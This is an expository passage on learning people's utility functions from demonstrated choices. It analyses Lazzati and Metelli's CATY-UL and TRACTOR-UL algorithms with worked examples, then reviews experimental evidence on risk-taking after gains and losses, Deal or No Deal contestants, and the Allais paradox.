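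The theorem shows how much data is enough. Lazzati and Metelli don't prove a lower bound for utility learning, but a simple argument gives a partial one. Suppose the demonstrator takes a sure amount instead of a gamble that wins with an unknown probability $q$. To know a candidate's score to within $\epsilon$, the observer may have to know $q$ to within about $\epsilon/H$, which takes on the order of $H^2/\epsilon^2$ samples whatever the algorithm. The number of transition samples must therefore grow at least as fast as $1/\epsilon^2$, but this argument doesn't show how it must grow with $S$, $A$ or higher powers of $H$.

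Lazzati proves that CATY-IRL, the corresponding algorithm for rewards, is worst-case optimal up to logarithmic factors when the states are few enough to list. Its data requirement also contains $S^2$. This result doesn't carry over to utilities, because a reward can have a separate value for every state, action and step, whereas a utility is a single curve. A finite list of curves can approximate every curve with slope at most $L$, and the logarithm of the list's length is proportional to $HL/\epsilon$. Applying the one-candidate guarantee to the whole list multiplies the number of transition samples by roughly that logarithm, which doesn't depend on $S$. In environments with very many states, this approach needs fewer samples than the theorem's bound, which contains $S^2$.

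Computation is a smaller obstacle than data. For $M$ candidates, the running time is of the order of

$$N\tau+MN\big(H\tau^E+S^2AH^2/\epsilon_0\big),$$

and memory is of the order of $SAHN+SAH^2/\epsilon_0$. (A full table of estimated transition probabilities would need another factor of $S$ in the first term.) In the example with four states and three actions, the 180,000-point grid requires about 43 million elementary operations per candidate and 86 megabytes for the planning table, which is easy for a laptop. With $L=10$ the planning table would take up almost nine gigabytes.

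Lazzati and Metelli ran CATY-UL on the choices of 15 people in a five-step environment. The run took less than an hour on a personal computer. They used the true transition probabilities, and the rewards already lay on the grid, so the run didn't test the sampling of transitions or the rounding of rewards.

An observer can't always sample the transitions at will. For rewards, Lazzati and colleagues study the case where the observer has only a fixed set of recorded data. The data may leave parts of the environment unexplored, and several sets of transition probabilities may fit it equally well, so Lazzati and colleagues define more cautious versions of the score. These versions need an amount of data inversely proportional to a measure of how well the recorded behaviour covers the environment. CATY-UL has no such version for utilities.

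## Extracting one utility from demonstrations

CATY-UL can test any candidate utility, but the observer must supply it. Lazzati and Metelli's second algorithm, TRACTOR-UL (short for "extractor for utility learning"), produces a utility. It starts from an arbitrary increasing curve and adjusts it step by step until the total non-compatibility is close to zero.

### Why a downhill search works

Treat $U$ as a list of values, one for each return $y$ on the grid. Let $\eta_i^\pi$ be the return distribution of policy $\pi$ in environment $i$, and $\eta_i^E$ the demonstrator's. The total non-compatibility is then

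$$F(U)=\sum_{i=1}^N\Big(\max_\pi\sum_y\eta_i^\pi(y)\,U(y)-\sum_y\eta_i^E(y)\,U(y)\Big).$$

For any fixed policy, expected utility is linear in the values of $U$. The maximum of several linear functions is convex, and it stays convex after subtracting another linear function or summing over environments. So $F$ is convex, and a downhill search cannot get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global. If the demonstrator is consistent, the minimizers of $F$ are the utilities that fit the demonstrations.

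The slope of the bowl has a simple form. Let $\pi_i^*$ be the best policy in environment $i$ under the current $U$. A tiny change in $U$ usually leaves it the best, so the gradient is

$$g(y)=\sum_{i=1}^N\big(\eta_i^{\pi_i^*}(y)-\eta_i^E(y)\big).$$

To reduce the objective, the algorithm lowers the utility of returns that the best policy produces more often than the demonstrator does, and raises the utility of returns that the demonstrator produces more often. If two policies tie for best, the objective has a kink at that point, and either policy gives a usable direction.

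Such a step moves towards every feasible utility at once, if it is short enough. Let $V$ be any feasible utility. Under $V$, no policy does better than the demonstrator's, so $\sum_y g(y)V(y)\le 0$. Under the current utility, $\sum_y g(y)U(y)=F(U)$. A step of size $\alpha$ therefore changes the squared distance to $V$ by at most

$$-2\alpha F(U)+\alpha^2\sum_y g(y)^2,$$

which is negative for small $\alpha$ as long as $U$ doesn't yet fit.

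*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) describes the analogous approach for rewards that are weighted sums of features. The observer looks for weights whose optimal policy produces the same expected feature counts as the demonstrator. In utility learning, the values of $U$ correspond to the weights, and the return probabilities correspond to the feature counts. The fixed scale, $U(0)=0$ and $U(H)=H$, rules out the all-zero answer, which remains possible for rewards.

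### The loop

According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), most IRL algorithms alternate between updating the reward and updating the policy. TRACTOR-UL does the same with a utility. It first estimates the transition probabilities and the demonstrator's return distributions, as CATY-UL does, and then repeats these steps $T$ times:

1. In each environment, find the best policy for the current utility by backward induction on the enlarged state space.
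2. Simulate $K$ runs of that policy with the estimated transition probabilities, and record how often each return occurs.
3. Subtract the demonstrator's return distribution, and add up the differences across environments.
4. Multiply the result by the step size $\alpha$ and subtract it from the current utility.
5. Replace the result with the nearest curve that starts at 0, ends at $H$, never decreases and has a slope of at most $L$.

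The output is the average of the $T$ utilities for which the loop computed a best policy, including the starting curve.

The second step adds avoidable noise. Once the policy is known, a forward pass through the enlarged states gives the policy's exact return distribution under the estimated transitions, and it takes less computation than planning.

The fifth step projects the curve onto the nearest permitted one, meaning the one with the smallest sum of squared changes over the grid points. Lazzati and Metelli constrain the slope between every pair of grid points, so the number of constraints grows with the square of the number of points. Constraining only neighbouring points is enough, since those constraints imply all the others. In both versions, the permitted curves form a convex set, and a standard quadratic programming solver can find the nearest one. If the set contains a feasible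 utility, the projection never moves the curve further from that utility.

### The two-action choice by hand

In the earlier two-action choice, suppose the observer knows the return probabilities exactly and starts from the straight line, with a grid step of €50 and a slope limit of 10.

Under the straight line the rejected action is better, by 1.40 to 1.35. The gradient is its return distribution minus the demonstrator's:

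| Return | Rejected action | Demonstrator | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| €150 | 0.8 | 0.5 | +0.3 |
| €200 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

The scale fixes the value of €200, so only the first two rows have any effect. One step of size 1 raises $U(1)$ from 1 to 1.2 and lowers $U(1.5)$ from 1.5 to 1.2. The new curve satisfies $U(1.5)\le\tfrac23+\tfrac23U(1)$, so the demonstrator's action is now the best one. The gradient is then zero, and the utility stops changing.

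A step size of 0.1 takes four steps:

| Steps taken | $U(1)$ | $U(1.5)$ | Non-compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 1.02 | 1.47 | 0.037 |
| 2 | 1.04 | 1.44 | 0.024 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 1.41 | 0.011 |
| 4 | 1.08 | 1.38 | 0 |

The average takes much longer to fit because it includes the early curves. With a step size of 0.1, it fits exactly only after the loop has produced 65 utilities. With a step size of 1, the average of the first two fits.

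The curve from the larger step has a flat stretch, because it gives €100 and €150 the same value. Someone with this utility would give up a sure €150 for a gamble that pays either €200 or €100, however small the chance of €200. The model requires a strictly increasing utility, but the algorithm has to allow flat stretches because, when a step makes the curve dip, there is no nearest strictly increasing curve. The observer can always find a closer one by making it flatter.

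Averaging replaces the exact tie with a small difference. After 70 rounds with a step size of 1, the average has $U(1)=1.197$ and $U(1.5)=1.204$. A person with this curve would still trade a sure €150 for a 1 per cent chance of €200 and otherwise €100. An observer who wants a steeper curve can mix in some of the straight line. Because non-compatibility is convex, a mixture with 10 per cent of the straight line has a non-compatibility of at most 10 per cent of the straight line's plus 90 per cent of the extracted curve's.

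Very long steps produce odder results. A step size of 100 takes $U(1)$ to 21 and $U(1.5)$ to −28.5. The nearest permitted curve is zero up to €150 and then rises to 2 at €200. This curve also fits the behaviour, but it describes a person who values only the top prize.

### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 5.2 gives conditions under which TRACTOR-UL works. The projection has to be exact, the demonstrator's true utility must have a slope of at most $L$, and the observer needs as much data as CATY-UL needs for many candidates. With suitable settings and

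$$T\ge\mathcal O\Big(\frac{N^4H^4L^2}{\epsilon^4}\Big)$$

rounds, the output then has a total non-compatibility of at most $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. This also holds for every way of filling in the curve between grid points that respects the slope limit. The settings in the proof are

$$\epsilon_0=\frac{\epsilon^2}{80N^2L^2H},\qquad \alpha=\frac{H\sqrt{\lfloor H/\epsilon_0\rfloor-1}}{2N\sqrt T},$$

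with a number of simulated runs, $K$, of the order of $N^2H^2/\epsilon^2$, up to logarithms.

The theorem assumes that the demonstrator behaves optimally, but the proof needs little change if they make mistakes. Its comparison with the true utility also works with any other permitted utility. So if no permitted utility fits perfectly, the output's non-compatibility is still within $\epsilon$ of the lowest achievable.

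For one environment with $H=5$, $L=10$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the formula for $T$ gives 625 million rounds without constants and about five trillion with the constants from the proof. Every round includes planning and a projection on the prescribed grid of 20 million points. Lazzati and Metelli used 70 rounds in their experiments.

Part of the gap comes from the loose bound on the grid error, which also made CATY-UL's grid finer than necessary. The simpler bound from the previous section allows a grid step proportional to $\epsilon/(NHL)$. The number of rounds then grows as $N^3H^4L/\epsilon^3$, which is about six million in this example, ignoring constant factors. This is still far more than 70, so the theorem doesn't explain why the experiments worked with so few rounds. The theorem covers the worst case, including a starting curve as far as possible from any curve that fits.

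### Step sizes in the experiments

Lazzati and Metelli first ran TRACTOR-UL on one person's choices in the five-step environment, picking that person arbitrarily from the 15. One unit of return was €1,000. They set $L=10$ and $K=10{,}000$, tried six step sizes from 0.01 to 10,000, and repeated each combination of settings five times.

Step sizes of 0.01, 0.5 and 5 barely changed the utility or its non-compatibility in 70 rounds. A step size of 100 worked best, and 10,000 did worse. The theorem's formula gives a step size of about 6.7 for 70 rounds on a grid with €10 spacing, which represents all the rewards in that environment exactly.

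They give two reasons why such large steps helped. One is that many utilities fit this person's choices, including some with long flat stretches, which lie at the edge of what the projection allows. A long step that ends on that edge can therefore produce a utility that fits the choices straight away.

The projection also cancels much of each change. Suppose the current utility is the straight line on the €10 grid, and a step raises its value at a single return by 0.1. That value now exceeds the values at the next few higher returns, so the projection spreads the increase over four points and leaves the original point only 0.04 higher. A step four times as long raises the point by 0.4, but the projection leaves it only 0.084 higher, about twice the effect of the shorter step.

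After a small step, the best policy often has the same return distribution as before, so the next gradient is also the same. One large step can then replace many small ones. But large steps magnify the noise from simulation. If a return has probability 0.1, its frequency in 10,000 runs has a standard error of 0.003, so with a step size of 100, noise typically shifts the return's utility by about 0.3 before the projection.

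In the simulated experiments, the best step size was 1. Lazzati and Metelli generated environments at random and gave the demonstrator an S-shaped utility, convex for small returns and concave for large ones. They computed the optimal policy for this utility and added noise. The smaller step size probably worked best because these demonstrators came close to maximising a smooth curve, so a good fit didn't require long flat stretches and very long steps would overshoot. A step size that works for one data set can be wrong by a factor of 100 for another, so an observer should try several and compare the resulting non-compatibility.

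They tracked non-compatibility over 70 rounds in five settings:

| What varied | Setting |
|---|---|
| Size of the environment | 20 states and 5 actions |
| | 100 states and 10 actions |
| | 1,000 states and 20 actions |
| Number of environments | 5 |
| | 20 |

In theory, adding states or actions makes each round slower but doesn't raise the theorem's bound on the number of rounds. Planning time is proportional to $S^2A$, so a round of planning takes about 10,000 times as long in the largest environment as in the smallest. Using 20 environments instead of one makes each round take 20 times as long and also raises the bound by a factor of 160,000.

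### The starting curve shapes the answer

TRACTOR-UL stops updating the utility once it fits the behaviour, so the output depends on the starting utility. In the two-action choice, one step of size 1 from each of four starting curves gives these utilities, all of which fit the behaviour perfectly. The last column gives the probability of winning €200, and otherwise nothing, at which the gamble is worth as much as a sure €100.

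| Starting curve | $U(0.5)$ | $U(1)$ | $U(1.5)$ | Equivalent chance of €200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{2G}$ | 1.00 | 1.52 | 1.52 | 76% |
| $G$ | 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 60% |
| $G^2/2$ | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 35% |
| $G^4/8$ | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.63 | 6% |

Under the starting curves, these chances are 71, 50, 25 and 6 per cent. The observed choice changed each answer by at most ten percentage points, while the answers differ from one another by up to 70. If the observer used these utilities to predict whether the person would take a sure €100 or an even chance of €200, he would predict the €100 from the first two and the gamble from the last two.

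The estimated utility of €50 never changed from the observer's starting assumption. No policy returns €50, so the gradient at that point is always zero, and the projection did not require changing it.

The person's choices in the five-step environment gave a similar result. Lazzati and Metelli started from $\sqrt{5G}$, $G$ and $G^2/5$, and found that the starting curve affected the height of the extracted utility but had little effect on its shape, which included a flat stretch from €1,000 to €3,000. Under the square-root curve, the best policy often returned less than €300 and sometimes more than €1,000, whereas the person's returns clustered around €500. The algorithm's gradient steps therefore raised the utility of returns near €500 and lowered it for returns above €1,000, until the curve there could get no flatter.

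TRACTOR-UL outputs one utility that fits the demonstrations, not an estimate of the person's true utility. Running the algorithm from several very different starting curves gives some idea of how wide the feasible set is, but it can't show the full width because the algorithm stops soon after it reaches the set.

### Other ways to choose

The observer could instead state a rule for choosing among the feasible utilities. Here are the results of five rules for the two-action choice:

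| Rule | $U(1)$ | $U(1.5)$ | Equivalent chance of €200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest to the straight line | 1.08 | 1.38 | 54% |
| Smallest maximum slope | 1.14 | 1.43 | 57% |
| Average, all pairs of values for €100 and €150 equally likely | 0.67 | 0.89 | 33% |
| Average, all triples of values for €50, €100 and €150 equally likely | 1.00 | 1.17 | 50% |
| Largest margin over the rejected action | 0 | 0 | 0% |

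Under the first rule, the inferred utility departs from risk neutrality only as far as the choices require. It is always unique, because a convex set has exactly one point nearest to the straight line that represents risk neutrality. The second rule finds the smallest slope limit $L$ compatible with the behaviour, so the observer doesn't have to guess $L$.

The largest-margin rule adapts Ng and Russell's rule of thumb for rewards. It does badly here because the margin is widest for a person who values only the €200 prize. Rawat and Rust report a more general objection from 2010, that margin methods require the demonstration to beat every alternative by a fixed amount, although real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes not the best available.

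The two averaging rules have a counterpart for rewards. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) derives simple formulas for the average reward function under three models of how people choose. For a given model, this average depends only on the demonstrator's policy and the states they visit, whereas the average utility function also depends on the transition probabilities, because they set the coefficients of the inequalities.

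An average requires a prior, and the two averages in the table show how much the prior matters. Both treat every increasing curve as equally likely, but one also includes a value for €50. Including it raises the average value of €100 from 0.67 to 1, because high values of €100 leave more room for the value of €50 below them. A prior that looks neutral on one grid is therefore not neutral on another. It would be better to base the prior on what other people have chosen in similar situations.

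An observer can also avoid choosing a single utility by sampling from the feasible ones, as Chajewska and colleagues did for decision trees. *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields* (2025) describes Bayesian Reward Extrapolation, which keeps a probability distribution over possible rewards. The method can then estimate the probability that a policy is unsafe, or a range for how well the policy will perform.

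For utilities, the observer could report the probability that the person would prefer a sure €100 to an even chance of €200. In the two-action choice, that probability is 25 per cent under the first prior and 50 per cent under the second.

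## What experiments with people show

Fifteen lab members told Lazzati and Metelli how they would play a five-step game, and TRACTOR-UL extracted the utility of one of them. Ten of the 15 changed their action when only their past earnings changed, which is consistent with a utility of the total return but not with risk neutrality. Larger studies also find that people take different risks after gains and losses, but some of those findings are hard to explain with a single fixed utility function.

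### A five-step game on paper

The game has four levels. The player starts at Medium and chooses one of three actions at each step. Staying gives a reward and keeps the player at the same level. Climbing gives no reward but moves the player up a level with probability 1/3. Cashing in gives twice the reward of staying but moves the player down a level with probability 1/5.

| Level | Stay | Climb | Cash in |
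|---|---|---|---|
| Low | €0 | €0 | €0 |
| Medium | €30 | €0 | €60 |
| High | €100 | €0 | €200 |
| Top | €500 | €0 | €1,000 |

A player who stays four times and then cashes in is guaranteed €180. A risk-neutral player would mostly climb until reaching Top and would average about €797.

The participants knew all the payoffs and probabilities. Lazzati and Metelli asked each participant what they would do in 33 situations, which combined a level, a step and the money earned so far. For the High level at the fourth step, for example, they asked about eight amounts between €0 and €1,000.

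They filled in the rest of each policy themselves. They assumed that everyone climbs at Low and cashes in on the last step. These choices are optimal under every increasing utility function, so the assumptions can hide mistakes but not attitudes to risk. For amounts they hadn't asked about, they used the person's answer for the nearest amount. The nearest amount was sometimes far off. For example, a player at Top on the fourth step may already have €1,000, but the questions about that situation covered only €0 and €60.

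Lazzati and Metelli treat the ten people whose answers varied with earnings as evidence for their model, because earlier models of inverse reinforcement learning don't allow for this. But a careless answer also makes a person look non-Markovian. Thirty of the 33 questions fall into six groups that share a level and a step, and a person counts as Markovian only if their answers match within every group. Even if nobody cared about past earnings, a 3.6 per cent chance of a slip on each answer, or roughly one slip per person, would make about ten out of 15 people look non-Markovian, because only a third would answer all 30 questions without a slip.

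Nobody answered the same question twice, so we don't know how often participants chose by mistake. If most of the ten whose answers changed took more risk as their earnings rose, mistakes would be an unlikely explanation, but the published count doesn't separate riskier answers from more cautious ones. The choices were also hypothetical. Participants imagined having earned €200, but they hadn't won or lost anything before they chose.

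### Four utility functions compared

Each participant also answered eight standard-gamble questions, in which they named the chance of winning €5,000 that they would consider as good as a sure amount between €10 and €2,000. Lazzati and Metelli joined each person's answers with straight lines to get a utility function, and used CATY-UL to compare it with three fixed curves.

The scores below are non-compatibilities as percentages of the best achievable expected utility, with $G$ in thousands of euros. The last column is calculated from the straight-line scores and the risk-neutral average of €797.

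| Participant | $\sqrt{5G}$ | Own standard gambles | $G$ | $G^2/5$ | Average winnings (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 39 | 39 | 70 | €490 |
| 2 | 28 | 76 | 58 | 86 | €330 |
| 3 | 8 | 11 | 18 | 32 | €650 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | €790 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 19 | €730 |
| 6 | 16 | 28 | 33 | 41 | €530 |
| 7 | 11 | 20 | 25 | 44 | €600 |
| 8 | 30 | 34 | 62 | 91 | €300 |
| 9 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | €790 |
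| 10 | 25 | 2 | 56 | 88 | €350 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | €790 |
| 12 | 6 | 8 | 16 | 35 | €670 |
| 13 | 8 | 21 | 16 | 28 | €670 |
| 14 | 11 | 17 | 25 | 44 | €600 |
| 15 | 28 | 51 | 60 | 91 | €320 |
| Mean | 13 | 22 | 28 | 45 | €570 |

The square-root curve has the lowest mean. It scores better than the person's own standard-gamble curve for 12 people and worse for two. For participant 10, one of those two, the square-root curve scores 25 per cent and the standard-gamble curve 2 per cent. All four curves fit participants 4 and 11 almost perfectly, so their choices provide very little evidence about which curve is theirs.

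In a summary for lay readers, Lazzati and Metelli write that their model outperforms existing approaches. The comparison between the square-root curve and the risk-neutral straight line only weakly supports this, because backward induction shows that a person with either curve would give the same answers to all 33 questions. They would climb from Medium on the first three steps and cash in there on the fourth, always climb from High, and always cash in at Top. Past earnings would never change their action. The square-root curve therefore can't explain the ten people whose answers did vary with past earnings, and it predicts nobody's answers better than the straight line does. Even someone with the convex curve $G^2/5$ would differ only on the nine questions about Medium on the fourth step, where they would climb.

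Dependence on earnings can appear in this game if the curve bends more sharply. Take a player at High on the fourth step, who will cash in on the fifth. Climbing leads to a further €1,000 with probability 1/3 and otherwise €200. Cashing in leads to €400 with probability 4/5 and otherwise €260. Staying gives a sure €300, which is never the best choice here. These are the certainty equivalents of the two risky actions, with $x$ in euros in the logarithmic curve:

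| Curve | Earned so far | Climb | Cash in | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | any amount | €467 | €372 | climb |
| Square root | €0 | €399 | €370 | climb |
| $\ln(1+x)$ | €0 | €342 | €367 | cash in |
| $\ln(1+x)$ | €200 | €377 | €369 | climb |

The straight line and the square root imply the same behaviour, but their mean scores differ greatly, mostly because equal losses of money can produce very different scores, as in the two-action choice. A policy whose certainty equivalent is half that of the best policy loses 29 per cent of utility under the square root, 50 per cent under the straight line and 75 per cent under the convex curve.

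Converting each person's scores into lost money puts the three curves on the same scale, with mean losses of about 23, 28 and 30 per cent. The square-root curve still gives the smallest loss for ten people, which is some evidence of caution, but the large gaps between the published averages mostly disappear. For participant 6, the convex curve now gives the smallest loss.

The standard-gamble curves test whether a utility measured in one task carries over to another. They score better than the straight line for ten people and worse for three. Lazzati and Metelli suggest that people can't apply their attitude toward a single gamble to a series of gambles. They also suspect that the square-root curve suits this simple game but would do worse than the standard-gamble curves in new games.

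The standard-gamble questions may also be at fault. For five of the eight amounts, a risk-neutral person would have to name a probability of 6 per cent or less. For €10 it is 0.2 per cent, and someone who rounds that up to 1 per cent gives €10 five times its risk-neutral utility.

### After a gain or a loss

Economists studied how past winnings affect risk-taking long before anyone applied inverse reinforcement learning to the question. In the classic experiments, some with real money, Richard Thaler and Eric Johnson found that people took more risk after a gain, which they called the house-money effect (*Gambling with the House Money and Trying to Break Even*, 1990). As *Effects of surrounding positive and negative experiences on risk taking* explains, the idea is that people who are ahead feel they are betting with someone else's money, and see a loss as a reduction in their gains until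 the winnings run out.

After a loss, people usually became more cautious, unless a gamble offered a chance to win back what they had lost. Thaler and Johnson called this exception the break-even effect. Reading the Markets' *Risk aversion, gambling with the house's money, and playing long shots* (2009) describes one problem that started with a loss of $30, after which participants could either do nothing or gamble to recover some of the money.

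A utility function of the total return can accommodate all of these patterns. In the coin game, the square-root curve implies boldness after gains and caution after losses. The break-even effect requires the curve to be convex just below the starting point. For example, if someone who is $30 down prefers a one-in-three chance of getting back to zero over a sure $10, their utility at −$20 must lie below the straight line joining their utilities at −$30 and zero.

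The difficulty is that the convex stretch of the utility function has to be exactly where the person started. An experimenter could test this by giving everyone an extra $30 at the start and counting it in the return. If people have a fixed utility function over the total return, the convex stretch will stay at the same total, but if they are trying to get back to where they began, it will move up by $30.

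More recent evidence mostly supports the effect of gains and is less clear about losses. *How Do Prior Gains and Losses Affect Subsequent Risk Taking?* found that individual bettors at horse races placed riskier bets after gains, mostly with the money they had won, and bet more cautiously after losses. They also liked to break even, but this didn't necessarily make their bets riskier. According to the paper, earlier studies disagree, with some finding more risk-taking after gains and others the opposite.

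In *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, Li and Feldman repeated 17 problems from a 1999 review by Thaler. They recruited 1,007 Americans online, and about 500 answered each problem. The original result held up in 11 problems, partly in three and not at all in three. Only three of the problems concern house money and breaking even, and the others range from lost theatre tickets to the value of old wine, so the overall tally is indirect evidence about risk-taking.

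The cause of the house-money effect also matters for utility learning. Peng, Miao and Xiao (2013), in *Why are gainers more risk seeking*, proposed that losing a stake hurts less when the stake came from earlier gambling profits. They tested this in two-stage gambles with 915 students. If this explanation is right, people should choose differently with €100 of winnings than with €100 of wages, even though both add the same amount to the total return.

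Another explanation is that people make a plan and then abandon it. *More skill, less bias?* (Lambrecht, 2023), a field study of online poker, cites recent work that attributes both chasing losses and the house-money effect to this dynamic inconsistency. Someone who maximises the expected utility of their total return has no reason to abandon a plan, because the best action in a given situation is the same whether they choose it in advance or on the spot. The 15 lab members only stated plans, so their answers can't show whether they would have kept to them. To find out, an experimenter would have to record each person's plan and then let them play.

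### Game shows with millions at stake

Post, van den Assem and colleagues (2008), in *Deal or No Deal?*, studied choices over much larger sums, made by 151 contestants on the Dutch, German and American versions of a television show. The contestant picks one of 26 briefcases, which in the Dutch version hold between €0.01 and €5 million, and opens the others over as many as nine rounds. After each round a "banker" offers a sure amount for the contestant's own briefcase. The first offer is usually below 10 per cent of the average remaining prize, and later offers approach 100 per cent.

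Post and colleagues classed contestants as losers in a given round if their prospects were among the worst third even if the next briefcase turned out well, and as winners if their prospects were among the best third even if it turned out badly. In the Dutch version, contestants with average luck accepted 31 per cent of offers, winners accepted 25 per cent and losers accepted 14 per cent, although the banker tended to make losers more generous offers. The German and American contestants showed the same pattern.

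When Frank, a Dutch contestant, opened the briefcase with the €500,000 prize, his average remaining prize fell from €102,006 to €2,508. He then turned down €2,400, and in the next round he refused an offer of 105 per cent of the average. In the last round he refused €6,000 for an even chance of €10 or €10,000, and won €10. Susanne, a German contestant, had been extremely lucky and faced an even chance of €100,000 or €150,000. She refused €125,000, exactly the average, and won €150,000.

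These cases are a harder test for a utility of the total return than the house-money experiments, because contestants earn nothing until the game ends, so their running total is zero at every decision. Under a fixed utility function, their choices should therefore depend only on the round, the remaining prizes and the banker's offers, not on how they reached that point.

Post and colleagues first fitted a flexible utility curve, with the contestant's existing wealth as one of the unknowns. For the Dutch contestants, it predicted 76 per cent of the choices correctly, but it wrongly implied that both winners and losers would stop playing sooner than they did. A contestant with the fitted curve would value an even chance of €1 million or nothing at only about €70,000, and an even chance of €10,000 or nothing at about €4,700, so Frank would have taken the €6,000. For the German contestants, the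 curve did not fit significantly better than risk neutrality.

A second model predicted 85 per cent of the Dutch choices. It measures gains and losses from a reference point that adjusts slowly to new circumstances. The second model has two more parameters than the first, and Post and colleagues tested both on the choices used to fit them, so some of the improvement may come from the extra flexibility.

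They illustrate the role of the reference point with an even chance of €25,000 or €75,000. With standard parameter values, someone who expected the average would value this gamble at €44,169. Someone whose prospects had been much larger, and who still judged outcomes against the €75,000, would value it at €52,255. Someone whose prospects had been smaller, and who now took the €25,000 for granted, would value it at €47,745. If the banker offered €46,000, only the first person would accept. Under a utility of the total return, the gamble has only one certainty equivalent for any given person.

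The television data alone don't rule out a fixed utility function. Winners and losers face different remaining prizes, so a single curve that is convex in the right places could fit both groups' choices. Frank's last choice, for instance, only requires the curve to be convex somewhere below €10,000. Post and colleagues make a similar point, and say that they neither accept nor reject any theory in their study.

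But they also ran the game in classrooms, with prizes ten times larger in some sessions than in others, so €100 could be a disappointing prize in one session and a lucky one in another. They found that the amounts had a limited effect on choices compared with what had happened earlier in the game. This is stronger evidence against a fixed utility function, because a utility function over total returns doesn't depend on what a person had expected to win.

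### Telling the causes apart

Under a utility of the total return, the order of past events shouldn't affect a choice once the state, the step and the earnings are fixed. One of the 33 situations in the five-step game is being at Medium on the third step with €60. A player can get there in three ways:

- cash in, then try to climb and fail
- try to climb and fail, then cash in
- stay twice

The three players have the same money and the same options, but their last actions were climbing, cashing in and staying, respectively. Someone who acts out of habit might repeat their last action. Someone who has just failed to climb might give up on climbing, or might feel that a success is due. Lazzati and Metelli told participants only the level, the step and the total, so their questions could not reveal these effects. The design is based on the assumption that the total is the only part of the past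 that matters.

Other causes of history dependence call for different comparisons:

| Possible cause | What to compare |
|---|---|
| Careless answers | The same question asked twice |
| Habit | Equal earnings after different last actions |
| Reference point | Equal earnings and options after different initial prospects |
| Source of the money | Equal earnings from wages and from winnings |
| Fatigue | The same situation early and late in a session |
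| Learning | The same situation before and after the person has seen outcomes |
| Hidden information | Equal earnings, with a hint given to half the people at random |

The first comparison is needed to interpret the others. If a person gives different answers to the same question 5 per cent of the time, a 5 per cent difference between two histories is no evidence that history affects their choices. The experimenter should also choose options that the person finds about equally good, because a small effect of history won't change a decision between very unequal ones. In the coin game, a player with the square-root curve who has won €100 could choose between another flip and sure amounts around €46. The experimenter would see whether the player switches from the flip to the sure amount at the same value after heads then tails as after tails then heads.

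The effects of fatigue and learning are easy to mistake for an attitude to risk because earnings tend to grow over time. A player with €400 has usually played longer and seen more outcomes than one with €30. Comparing players at the same step removes much of this problem. Displaying the probabilities throughout also leaves players less to learn.

Hidden information is harder to deal with outside the laboratory. Post and colleagues left out the daily Italian, French and Spanish versions of the show because the banker there knows what is in the briefcases, so an offer may contain a clue. A contestant who refuses a good offer in those versions may have learned something from earlier offers. Similarly, investors may become cautious after a loss because they now believe the market is riskier.

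History also matters in tasks where no money accumulates. In *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) describe human experts as generally non-Markovian, citing work by Mandlekar and colleagues (2022) on people who demonstrate tasks for robots. If the only reward comes when the robot finishes the task, the accumulated reward is zero until then, so it can't explain why the person's actions depend on what came before. A more natural explanation is that the person is following a plan or correcting a mistake, and the recorded state doesn't include this.

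To separate these causes, the observer needs to know the order of events, not only people's final earnings. Lazzati and Metelli prove that for any demonstrator, however they use the past, some policy that uses only the state, the step and the earnings so far produces the same return distribution. They construct this policy by averaging the demonstrator's action probabilities over all histories with the same earnings.

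A coin-game player could follow the best policy for the square-root curve except when they have €100 after two rounds, where they flip if the win came second but take the €40 if it came first. A player who instead chose between flipping and taking the €40 at random, with equal probability, would have the same return distribution. CATY-UL uses only returns, so it can't distinguish the two players. With unlimited data, it would give the square-root curve a non-compatibility of just 0.012 for both, even though the first player's choice at €100 reverses with the order of wins.

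## Other models of risk attitude and what they can recover

Utility learning assumes that people rank plans by expected utility, so a person who prefers one lottery to another must still prefer it when both are mixed with a third lottery in the same proportion. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices in which many people violate this independence condition.

### Choices that no utility function fits

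| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | €1 million for certain | 10%: €5 million; 89%: €1 million; 1%: nothing |
| Second choice | 11%: €1 million; otherwise nothing | 10%: €5 million; otherwise nothing |

Many people take A in the first choice and B in the second. With amounts in millions and $U(0)=0$, these choices imply

$$0.11\,U(1)\ge 0.10\,U(5)\quad\text{and}\quad 0.10\,U(5)\ge 0.11\,U(1).$$

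Both inequalities hold only if $U(1)$ is exactly 10/11 of $U(5)$, in which case the person is indifferent between the options in both choices. If they strictly prefer what they chose, no utility function can explain both choices.

An observer who sees only the two actions could miss the problem, because CATY-UL gives a perfect score to any curve with that ratio. Someone with such a curve would refuse to swap an 11 per cent chance of €1 million for a 9.9 per cent chance of €5 million, but people who chose B in the second choice would probably accept.

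The Allais paradox may be weaker when lotteries are played out in stages. Suppose the person first has an 11 per cent chance of getting to choose at all. In both of Allais's problems, they would then choose between a sure €1 million and a ten-in-eleven chance of €5 million. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022) reviewed 81 experiments in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* and found the paradox more likely with large hypothetical prizes, and when people saw each lottery as a single list of outcomes instead of in stages.

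Matthew Rabin's calibration theorem (2000) shows how sharply a concave utility of wealth must bend to account for turning down small bets. If someone with such a utility function turns down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110, however much money they have, they must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum.

To see why, let $r$ be the utility of the person's last $100. They refuse the bet, so the next $110 adds at most $r$. They would refuse it again if they were richer, so each further $110 is worth at most 10/11 of the one before. Even an unlimited prize therefore adds at most $11r$. In the other direction, the value of $100 rises by at least 10 per cent with every $200 lost, so losing $1,000 costs at least

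$$2r\,(1+1.1+1.1^2+1.1^3+1.1^4)\approx12.2\,r.$$

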